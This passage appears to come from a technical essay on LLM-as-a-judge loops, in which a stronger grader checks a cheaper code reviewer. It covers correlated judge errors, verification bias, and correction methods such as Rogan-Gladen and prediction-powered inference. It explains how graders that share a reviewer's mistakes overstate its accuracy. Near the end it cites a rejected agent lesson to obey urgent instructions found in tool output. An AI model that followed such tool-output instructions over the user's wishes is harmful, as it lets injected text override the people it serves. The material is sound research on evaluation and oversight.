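*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% by chance). Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right if it matched the grader's own, as with the 8 hidden errors in the example.

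Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as Scott's pi but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is that probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. CAPA is 0 if the models agree no more than their accuracies imply. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

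They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A grader from the reviewer's own family is therefore likely to be too lenient. Choosing a grader from another family helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, while reviews by two different models shared 37% to 46%.

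However, the trend that Goel and colleagues found concerns models of similar ability, while a correction loop pairs a strong model with a weaker one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) covers both cases, using 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the judge has to pick the better answer. It measured the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. In the 100-item example, the correlation is 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on more than 90% of the pairs, had an average error correlation of 0.56 and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average was only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones.

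This is encouraging for a loop with a large capability gap. In that test, the small models were wrong on 34% of the pairs and the frontier models on 11%. At a correlation of 0.07, a typical small model and frontier model would both be wrong on about 5% of items, so the strong model would catch roughly six in seven of the weak one's errors. The advantage depends on the task, though. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the same frontier models averaged 68% accuracy and the small ones 65%, so a disagreement there would be little evidence of which was wrong.

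Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reported a less encouraging result in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, with JEV as the cheap judge. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts that people had rated on graded scales. Three judges that cost more than JEV repeated its answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Models from the same vendors' higher price tiers repeated it in 94.8%.

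The two results can be reconciled. Rao and Callison-Burch selected confident errors, which models are more likely to share than other errors, and their labels were ratings of qualities such as the grammar of an essay or the helpfulness of a reply. Among items with several raters, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Some of these "errors" may arise because the models interpret the criteria alike but differently from the raters. If so, a stronger grader will be better at correcting a reviewer's faulty reasoning than its interpretation of a vague standard, which is consistent with the pattern in *JEV-as-a-Judge*.

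Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. Under a standard formula, $k$ judges with average error correlation $\phi$ are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\phi)$ independent judges. The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation can also understate how often models all fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more often than their average correlation of 0.46 would suggest.

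Few studies recheck the cases where judges agree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors that give in to students' mistakes, rechecked 100 random cases where two model judges had agreed and overturned 10 of the verdicts, all of them passes. The error rate is about the same in the 100-item example, where 8 of 86 agreements are wrong.

### More agreement without more accuracy

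*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether rules that make judges agree more with each other also make them agree more with people. The five judges came from three providers: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and chat replies from USR Topical-Chat, all of which had human ratings.

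An editor, also Claude Opus 5.5, first split each set of scoring instructions into separate clauses. The judges applied every clause to a development set, which showed where they disagreed most. The editor then rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five for each quality being scored and never more than half. It could read the cases that had divided the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, the procedure also added examples on which all five judges had agreed. As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest, to check whether any gain came simply from adding detail and examples.

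| Dataset | Agreement among judges, against the original instructions | Agreement among judges, against the control | Agreement with people, against the original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The figures for agreement among judges are changes in Krippendorff's alpha, while those for agreement with people use a different measure for each dataset. On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, and rewriting random clauses produced almost none of that gain. The judges' agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a modest loss or a small gain is still possible. Han and Kim ran no test that could rule out an effect.

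None of the changes on the other two datasets met the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. On HealthBench, the rewritten clauses affected only 15% of the items, which would dilute any effect. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote disputed clauses than after it rewrote random ones, though each difference could be due to chance. The editor came from the same family as three of the five judges, which may have helped those judges interpret its wording the same way.

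The procedure never used a human label, which probably explains the result on SummEval. If a clause has two plausible readings, an editor can word it so that all five judges read it the same way, but it can't tell which reading the experts meant. The experiment is therefore evidence about consensus, and it doesn't count against a grader that can run tests or see what later happened to a change. It applies most closely when the grader reads the same item and instructions as the reviewer and the dispute is about what a criterion means. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to resolve them.

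### Letting the grader abstain

In the experiments so far, the grader has had to label every item. AutoRefine instead starts from the outcomes of code changes. Its grader, which Shahidi and colleagues call a teacher, can abstain when it can't explain an outcome from the code. The grader can also correct a label that the code clearly contradicts, but it did so for only 2 of 512 changes in the largest run.

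Shahidi and colleagues first tried this on code changes written by an AI agent, where hidden tests supplied the outcomes. The grader saw neither the tests nor a reference solution. Among 85 tasks, it kept all 72 passes but set aside 12 of the 13 failures, each time because the code looked correct and only the hidden tests showed the fault. Rules based on such failures would have pushed the reviewer to reject code that looks exactly like good code.

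The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the grader could see the labels and discarding every failure would have produced almost the same split. Abstention also removed most of the failures from the training set, and the resulting reviewer caught only 5 of the 13 failures in the validation set.

To find out whether people could see these faults, Shahidi and colleagues had two teams of engineers review 56 tasks, spending about five minutes on each, without knowing the outcomes or the grader's decisions. The grader had abstained on 25 failures. One team recognised 2 of these as incorrect and the other recognised 3, which supports the decision to abstain. But each team also recognised only 1 of the 11 failures that the grader had kept, so the review doesn't show that the grader can tell visible faults from invisible ones. A little evidence that it can comes from its justifications,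 in which 4 of the 5 claims that could be checked mechanically were true.

A test with deliberately wrong labels measures the benefit better. Shahidi and colleagues took 185 changes by an agent that tries to make programs faster, labelled each by whether the team had merged or abandoned it, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The grader set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes that were now labelled "abandoned", but only 16 of the 73 that the team had really abandoned. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%, whereas discarding the same number at random would not have changed it. In a repeat on the tasks with hidden tests, the share fell further, from 25.2% to 14.0%, but there the grader did no better than a rule that discards every failure.

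The grader did much worse on errors in the other direction. It kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes that now had the label "merged", and 10 of 11 mislabelled failures in the hidden-test data. Shahidi and colleagues had written its prompt to protect good changes, and they note that a team with other priorities can alter it. Still, the weakness is serious for a reviewer whose job is to find faults. The reviewer, the grader and a hurried engineer are all likely to pass a change that looks sound but contains a bug, and if the team merges it, the recorded outcome will make their mistake look correct.

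### Merged and abandoned changes as labels

Merge decisions are convenient labels because they take no extra work to collect and keep arriving as the code changes. But a team may abandon a change because it duplicates other work or something newer has replaced it, or a clean-up bot may close it for inactivity. In the workflow that Shahidi and colleagues studied, most abandoned changes never reached a code reviewer because the team running the agent had discarded them as drafts. If developers see the automated reviewer's verdict before deciding whether to merge, it may also influence their decision.

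On 512 such changes, with their real labels, the grader abstained on 60% of those abandoned after review, 32% of abandoned drafts and 5.5% of merged changes. Code reviewers' comments provide an independent check. Among changes abandoned after review for a stated reason, the comments pointed to a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 that the grader kept and 14 of the 38 on which it abstained. The grader was therefore better than chance at separating code problems from other reasons, but it discarded 14 useful examples. Shahidi and colleagues recommend asking people to say why they abandon a change, which would give the editor better material for rules. Many abstentions are also a sign that the reviewer needs more information, such as test results.

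A grader with no outcome to explain can't abstain in this way. It has only its own confidence to go by, which is a weaker guide. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 reported a confidence of at least 0.9 on 25% to 41% of the preference comparisons it got wrong. Abstaining below 0.9 would not have prevented those errors.

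## Which verdicts to grade and how to estimate precision

Most teams will want to grade flags rather than passed items, because flags are far fewer, developers complain about them, and each graded flag counts directly towards precision. If the labels are right, a random sample of flags is enough to estimate precision. In the 10,000-item example, a team that grades 200 of the 1,000 flags will find about 96 correct and estimate precision at 48%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points.

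The same 200 grades can't be used to estimate recall. Every fault in the sample is one the reviewer caught, so recall computed from graded flags is always 100%, no matter how many faults the reviewer missed.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so little is known about how many of the others have it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021), verifying only positive results makes a test's sensitivity (the medical word for recall) look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) look too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011) cites a review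 that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately

To estimate recall, the team also has to grade some items that the reviewer passed. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged items separately, for example 200 of the 1,000 flags and 300 of the 9,000 unflagged items, than to draw 500 items at random from the whole stream. A random draw would include only about 50 flags, which would double the margin on precision to 14 points. The team then weights the results so that each graded flag counts as 5 flags and each graded unflagged item counts as 30 items.

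If every label is correct and the sample contains the expected counts, the grader finds 96 correct flags and 4 missed faults. The estimate is $96 \times 5 = 480$ faults caught and $4 \times 30 = 120$ missed, which gives the true recall of 480/600, or 80%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 96/100, or 96%.

Begg and Greenes proposed essentially this calculation for medical tests. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022) explains that their method estimates how many unverified participants have the condition from the proportion of verified participants who have it. This works only if the verified cases in each group are typical of the rest, so it would fail if the only unflagged changes graded were those that somebody later complained about.

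The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate because it depends on about four cases. With 4 faults found in 300 items, the 95% confidence interval for missed faults among the 9,000 runs from about 33 to 304, so recall could be anywhere from 61% to 94%. The 2008 study reached the conclusion in its title for tests with few false negatives, which is the situation here.

Grading more items where faults are likely can find many more missed faults without making the estimate of their total much more precise. Suppose a second cheap reviewer picks out 500 of the 9,000 unflagged items, and these include 60 of the 120 missed faults. If the team grades 150 of the 500 and 150 of the other 8,500, it will find about 19 missed faults, compared with about 4 if it grades 300 drawn at random from all 9,000. The extra faults are useful to the editor, but the standard error of the estimated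 total stays at about 60. This is because the other half of the missed faults are scattered over 8,500 items, and each one found there adds about 57 to the estimate.

Recall estimates are also very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly reports a fault in 2% of the good items, it will report about 6 false faults in the sample of 300, compared with 4 real ones, and the estimated recall will fall from 80% to about 62%. A person can check all ten reported faults in an afternoon, which makes this one of the best uses of human time in the loop.

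If the grader confirms 80 of 200 flags, rejects 80 and abstains on 40, precision is 50% among the 160 flags it decided. Over all 200, precision could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the team should report that range too.

### Correcting for the grader's own mistakes

*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023), a review of medical methods, notes that an imperfect reference standard causes bias of its own. The team can remove this bias from a precision estimate if it knows how often the grader marks correct verdicts as wrong and wrong verdicts as correct.

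Let $\theta$ be the true precision. Applied to flags, the grader's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of correct flags that it confirms, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of false alarms that it rejects. The grader confirms some correct flags and some false ones, so the share of flags it confirms is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the grader confirms 432 of the 480 correct flags and 104 of the 520 false alarms. That makes 536 out of 1,000, so a true precision of 48% looks like 53.6%. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its authors published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

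$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here that is $(0.536 - 0.2)/0.7$, or 48%.

This grader overstates a reviewer's precision when the true value is below two thirds and understates it when the true value is higher. It also makes improvements look smaller, because its errors multiply every difference in precision by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, a quantity known as Youden's $J$. The rule in the example raises precision by 9.5 points, from 48% to 57.5%, but the share of flags that the grader confirms rises by only 6.65 points, from 53.6% to 60.25%, if the grader's error rates stay the same.

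The two rates have to come from this reviewer's flags, with labels more reliable than the grader's, such as careful human verdicts or decisive tests. The grader's accuracy on a public benchmark or over the whole stream is not a substitute, because the grader and the reviewer share errors, and every false alarm is an error by the reviewer. In the earlier 100-item table, the grader was wrong on 10% of all items but on 40% of the items the reviewer got wrong.

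The correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the formula divides by $J$. The table shows this effect for a true precision of 48% and 200 graded flags, assuming the team knows the grader's error rates exactly.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | $J$ | Share of flags the grader confirms | 95% margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 48.0% | ±6.9 points |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53.6% | ±9.9 points |
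| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 59.2% | ±17.0 points |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 59.6% | ±34.0 points |

In practice the team has to estimate the error rates too, which widens the margin further. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this second source of uncertainty. To a good approximation, the variance of the corrected estimate is

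$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of flags that only the grader has judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of false and correct flags in the human-labelled set. With 200 graded flags and 50 human labels of each kind, the margin for the grader in the second row grows from 9.9 points to 14.

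A team with 100 human labels could also ignore the grader and count how many of those flags are correct. If the flags are a random sample, the margin is 9.8 points, which is better than 14. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats this count, assuming that grades are free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula requires both to be above about 0.85 even in the most favourable case, where half the verdicts are positive. They then tested seven models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition there, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

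### Why one correction can mislead before and after a rule

Grader error rates measured on one version of the reviewer may not apply to later versions. A new rule changes which cases the reviewer flags, and the grader may err at a different rate on those still flagged.

The grader's specificity probably falls as rules are added. The editor writes rules against false alarms that the grader has rejected, so each rule tends to remove the kinds that the grader is good at spotting. Before the example rule, the grader rejected 416 of 520 false alarms, a specificity of 0.8. The rule removes 180 of the 520. If the grader had rejected 171 of those 180, it now rejects 245 of the remaining 340, and its specificity drops to 0.72.

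The grader now confirms 509 of 800 flags (63.6%), of which 414 are correct and 95 are false. Correcting this with the old rates gives 62.3%, but the true precision is 57.5%. The rule therefore appears to raise precision by 14.3 points, when the real gain is 9.5. The uncorrected figures show a gain of 10.0 points, so the correction has made the comparison less accurate here.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general formula for this bias. In the notation used here, with $\theta$ the true precision after the rule and $\Delta q$ the change in each of the grader's rates, the estimate is off by

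$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

The same small $J$ that widens the margin therefore also magnifies any mismatch, and grading more flags doesn't reduce the bias.

Fiedler shows how bad this can get with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Stronger models judged whether each answer's reasoning was sound, without seeing the final answer or an answer key. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

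In that case, measuring $J$ separately for each model would have given a clear warning, but it would not have done so on mathematics questions. There, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in $J$ could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Two prompts for the same reviewer will share most of their flags, so their mismatch should usually be smaller than that between two different models. Still, a team needs human labels for both versions before it can rely on a corrected comparison. When the grader's accuracy varies by kind of case, the team can also make a separate estimate for each kind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a stratified method for this.

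### How many flags to grade

Even a perfect grader needs a larger sample than most people would guess. Suppose the team grades 200 random flags before the rule and another 200 after it, and finds precisions of 48% and 57.5%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{200} + \frac{0.575 \times 0.425}{200}} = 0.0497$$

so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.2 to 19.2 points. After 400 grades, the team can't quite rule out that the rule did nothing, and if it did help, the gain could be anything up to 19 points.

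The team would need about 430 graded flags from each version to have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. With the imperfect grader from the example, the visible gain falls to 6.65 points if the grader's error rates stay fixed. This raises the requirement to about 870 flags per version, more than the 800 that the new version raises on the whole stream. In general, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the visible difference, so a rule with half the effect needs four times as many grades.

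A typical rule concerns a single kind of flag and will change overall precision by less than the rule in the example. If a team compares separate samples from month to month, most of the difference it sees will therefore be sampling noise.

### Running both prompts on the same items

Comparing the old and new prompts is much easier if the team runs both on the same items. Running the cheap reviewer twice costs little, and the flags on which both prompts agree cancel out of most of the calculation.

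In the example, 800 flags appear under both prompts and 200 appear only under the old one. Let $k$ be the precision of the 800 kept flags and $r$ that of the 200 removed flags. Precision is $0.8k + 0.2r$ before the rule and $k$ after it, so the gain is

$$k - (0.8k + 0.2r) = 0.2(k - r)$$

The team now grades 100 kept flags and 100 removed ones. With true values of 57.5% and 10%, the standard error of the gain is 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 7.2 to 11.8 points. This interval is less than a quarter as wide as the earlier one, with half as many grades. Most of the improvement comes from the factor of 0.2, since any error in $k$ affects both precisions almost equally.

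Grading the removed flags also lets the team estimate the recall lost to a rule, without searching the 9,000 unflagged items. If 10 of the 100 graded flags are correct, the rule has made the reviewer miss about 20 real faults, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 35. The team can repeat this check for each new rule, before losses build up over many rounds. It can also judge whether removing the flags was worthwhile, since under the costs assumed earlier a flag is worth raising only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being correct.

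In practice, editing one instruction can create new flags elsewhere, so the team should also sample from the flags that only the new prompt raises. Some verdicts will change even if the prompt doesn't. Mistral Large's verdicts varied between runs on the same test answers, so Fiedler ran it five times and averaged the results. Running the old prompt twice shows how many flags appear or disappear when the prompt stays the same.

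Pairing removes noise caused by different items, but it does not correct the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly labels the removed flags as false alarms, the interval will be narrow but in the wrong place. People should therefore check some of the removed flags.

### Combining many grades with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) also combines many labels from the grader with a small number from people, but it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The team measures the grader's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled, then subtracts that error from the estimate based on all the grader's labels.

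Suppose the grader judges all 1,000 flags and people label a random 100 of them. On those 100, the grader confirms 54 flags and people find 48 correct, so the grader overestimates precision by 6 points. It confirms 53.6% of the other 900, so the estimated precision is 53.6% minus 6 points, or 47.6%.

PPI++ refines this method by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the grader. It takes the precision in the human-labelled sample and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the grader's confirmation rate on the unlabelled flags and its rate on the labelled ones. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader out. The best value depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track people's. If the grader is useless, the best value is zero, so the estimate uses only the human labels and stays stable.

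Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for pass-or-fail labels PPI++ has the smallest possible variance in large samples, followed by the original method and then Rogan-Gladen. The example grader gives the same order:

| Method, with 100 human labels and 900 further grades | 95% margin on precision |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.8 points |
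| Rogan-Gladen | ±11.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.3 points |

The difference is larger when the grader is weak. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. They treated users' votes as the truth and made 10% of them, between 41 and 49 votes, available for correcting the judges' results. The judges' $J$ was only 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 100, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals are too wide to be useful.

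Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which is that the labelled flags don't have to be a random sample of the flags whose precision the team wants to know. The labelled set can contain extra false alarms, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the stream. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, half of the test answers were correct, while the share in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, but prediction-powered inference did not. A team that has built a balanced set for its editor would therefore need to reweight it before using it for prediction-powered inference, and drawing a fresh random sample is usually simpler.

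PPI++ can also fail to correct for a bad grader. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it used labels from both models and correctly put Gemma ahead. But with Mistral Large as the grader, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its 95% interval excluded the true value.

### How many human labels a grader can save

In the last table, adding the grader's 900 verdicts to 100 human labels was worth about as much as adding 80 more human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that savings of this size are often close to the best a team can expect.

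They consider a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts on a model's outputs, and true labels for a random sample of those outputs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. However many verdicts the judge gives, no unbiased method that treats it as a black box can make each true label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under that condition, a judge can save at most half of the human labels.

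A loop with a stronger grader is supposed to violate that condition. For a grader that makes only a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the evaluated model, Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit of $2/\epsilon$ for prediction-powered inference. In the 100-item example from the previous section, the grader made half as many mistakes as the reviewer, so each human label could give at most as much precision as four labels without the grader. With the errors that the two models shared, $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and each label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels without the grader.

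Their experiments, which used models that are now old, gave similar results. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the factor rose above two only when the best models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, although GPT-4 was the stronger model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped a little. A grader that is much stronger than the reviewer can therefore save more labels than one that is only modestly stronger.

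A grader can agree closely with people and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of flags are correct, a grader that confirms nine in ten at random has no bias and agrees with the truth 82% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information about which flags are correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at any level of agreement short of 100%. A team should therefore calculate $\rho^2$ on its human-labelled flags to find out how much its grader helps.

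The limit is looser when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which is another reason to let the grader run tests. The limit also applies only to measurement, so a grader that saves few labels may still find plenty of mistakes for the editor to work on.

For the example grader, $\rho^2$ on flags is 0.49 and the factor is 1.97. Estimating the reviewer's precision to within 5 points would take about 384 human labels without the grader, and still about 195 with unlimited grades from it.

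## Whether the weaker reviewer follows a rule, and only where it applies

A rule can fail even when the labels are accurate, the wording is good and the estimate of precision is sound, because the weaker reviewer may not apply it correctly. The reviewer may ignore the rule and keep making the same mistake, or it may apply the rule to cases the editor didn't intend and get wrong what it used to get right. Stronger wording might fix the first problem but would probably worsen the second, so a team needs to know which one it has.

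### Criteria that a small judge ignores

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdict changes when its criterion is reversed. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 that is small enough to be a realistic choice for a cheap reviewer. It read a medical conversation from HealthBench, an answer and one criterion, and decided whether the answer met the criterion. Another small model, Mistral-7B, then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the judge decided again. Since the conversation and answer stayed the same, the verdict should have flipped every time.

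The judge's verdict flipped between a criterion and its opposite in 16.8% of pairs when Gemma 7B had written the answer and in 32.2% when Llama 3.1 8B had. The judge found that the answer violated both the criterion and its opposite in 82.4% and 64.7% of pairs, respectively.

The flips are no evidence that the judge was following the criterion. It accepted only 9% of Gemma's answers and 19% of Llama's, counting both versions of the criteria. If its two verdicts in each pair had been unrelated, the rates at which it accepted answers would have produced flips in about 17% of Gemma's pairs and 33% of Llama's, almost exactly as observed.

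Some of the missing flips may have been correct, though, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, an answer that never mentions a vaccine fails both "recommends the vaccine" and "advises against the vaccine". Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand but don't report how many were sound.

Their other experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the criterion and changing the answer. For each criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Over 493 usable pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7%, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest. About 60% of its individual verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may be Mistral's, because a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't always write an answer that meets a medical criterion.

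Bagaria and colleagues say that model capacity is not the problem, but they tested only this one judge, and a newer small model might do much better. A team therefore has to check whether its own reviewer responds to a rule. For code, it could take a function in which an earlier line guarantees a value, delete that line, and see whether the verdict changes.

The wording of a criterion may also influence verdicts regardless of the item. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this is expected, since any judge will fail more answers on a demanding criterion. But verdicts also tended to be negative when the criterion contained words such as "fail", which is a reason to test a new rule on many good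 items as well as on the errors it was written for.

### Many rules in one prompt

The judge in those experiments had one criterion at a time, while a live reviewer may have forty rules. Only a few will be relevant to any given item, and the reviewer may wrongly apply any of the others.

If each of forty rules misfires independently on 0.2% of the items it doesn't concern, about 7.7% of items will have at least one misfire. In the stream of 10,000 items, that is 770, more than the 600 that have faults, although not every misfire would change a verdict. A team that tested each rule separately on 100 unrelated items would see no misfires for about four in five rules.

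The editor should therefore test a new rule inside the full live prompt. If the rule works alone but stops working when the other rules are present, the prompt is probably too crowded, and the editor should merge or drop rules before adding more. The number of rules a small reviewer can handle will vary from team to team, because it depends on how long the rules are, how much they overlap and how hard each is to apply.

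Another approach is to show the reviewer only the rules that match the item. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, attach a condition to every stored lesson and retrieve at most five whose conditions fit the current situation. Anthropic's instruction files for code are similar, since each applies only within its own directory. This keeps the prompt short, but the selection step can also make mistakes.

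### Harm just outside a rule's scope

Tang and colleagues studied agents, language models that carry out tasks such as booking a flight or editing a calendar. In a preliminary experiment, an agent wrote itself a free-form lesson after each task, so no stronger model was involved. Tang and colleagues then ran the agent with and without the lesson on four groups of cases, and a program checked whether it succeeded:

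- the original task and small variations of it;
- tasks with the same underlying pattern but different details;
- tasks that looked similar but to which the lesson should not apply;
- tasks that the agent had already solved.

Many lessons improved results on tasks with the same pattern but harmed them on tasks that only looked similar. Broad advice with no stated conditions did more harm than specific lessons, both on these lookalikes and on tasks the agent had already solved. Keeping only the lessons that improved the original task didn't prevent the harm, and errors built up as the agent stored more lessons.

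For their main experiments, Tang and colleagues built a test that each lesson must pass before the agent stores it. The lesson must raise the average score by at least 3 points on 8 cases it should help, fail on no more than 5% of 16 cases chosen to break it, and lower the average score by no more than 1 point on 16 previously solved cases.

In one run, Tang and colleagues' system accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped enough on the cases they were meant for and would have passed a test for improvement alone. These 101 failed on 22.8% of the cases chosen to break them, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons.

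Removing the cases chosen to break a lesson only reduced the average improvement from 12.9 to 11.7 points, but it raised the share of accepted lessons that did harm on held-out cases from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the program that checked success with a language model's opinion also raised that share, to 9.4%. Loops in which the grader can only read the code may therefore accept more harmful lessons.

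An editor can repair a rule that is too wide by narrowing when it applies. One calendar lesson was that the agent should edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This improved the target cases by 10.4 points, but the lesson also took effect when users wanted to create a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder, and it failed 3 of the 16 cases chosen to break it. The narrower version applies only if exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. It failed none of the 16 cases and kept 7.6 of the 10.4 points.

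Some harmful lessons contain no useful rule. Another lesson was that the agent should obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against what the user wanted. It helped on some target cases but failed on 5 of the 16 others. The system rejected it because no simple condition separated the cases where it helped from those where it failed.

Sixteen cases give only a weak guarantee. One failure in 16 is already 6.25%, so a lesson must pass all 16 to meet the 5% limit. Even then, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 17% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a team would need 59 cases without a failure. With about eight cases per lesson, Tang and colleagues' targeted selection found roughly twice as many bad lessons as random selection did. For a code reviewer, the useful cases are those that resemble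 the ones in the rule but need the opposite verdict.

### Counting gains and regressions separately

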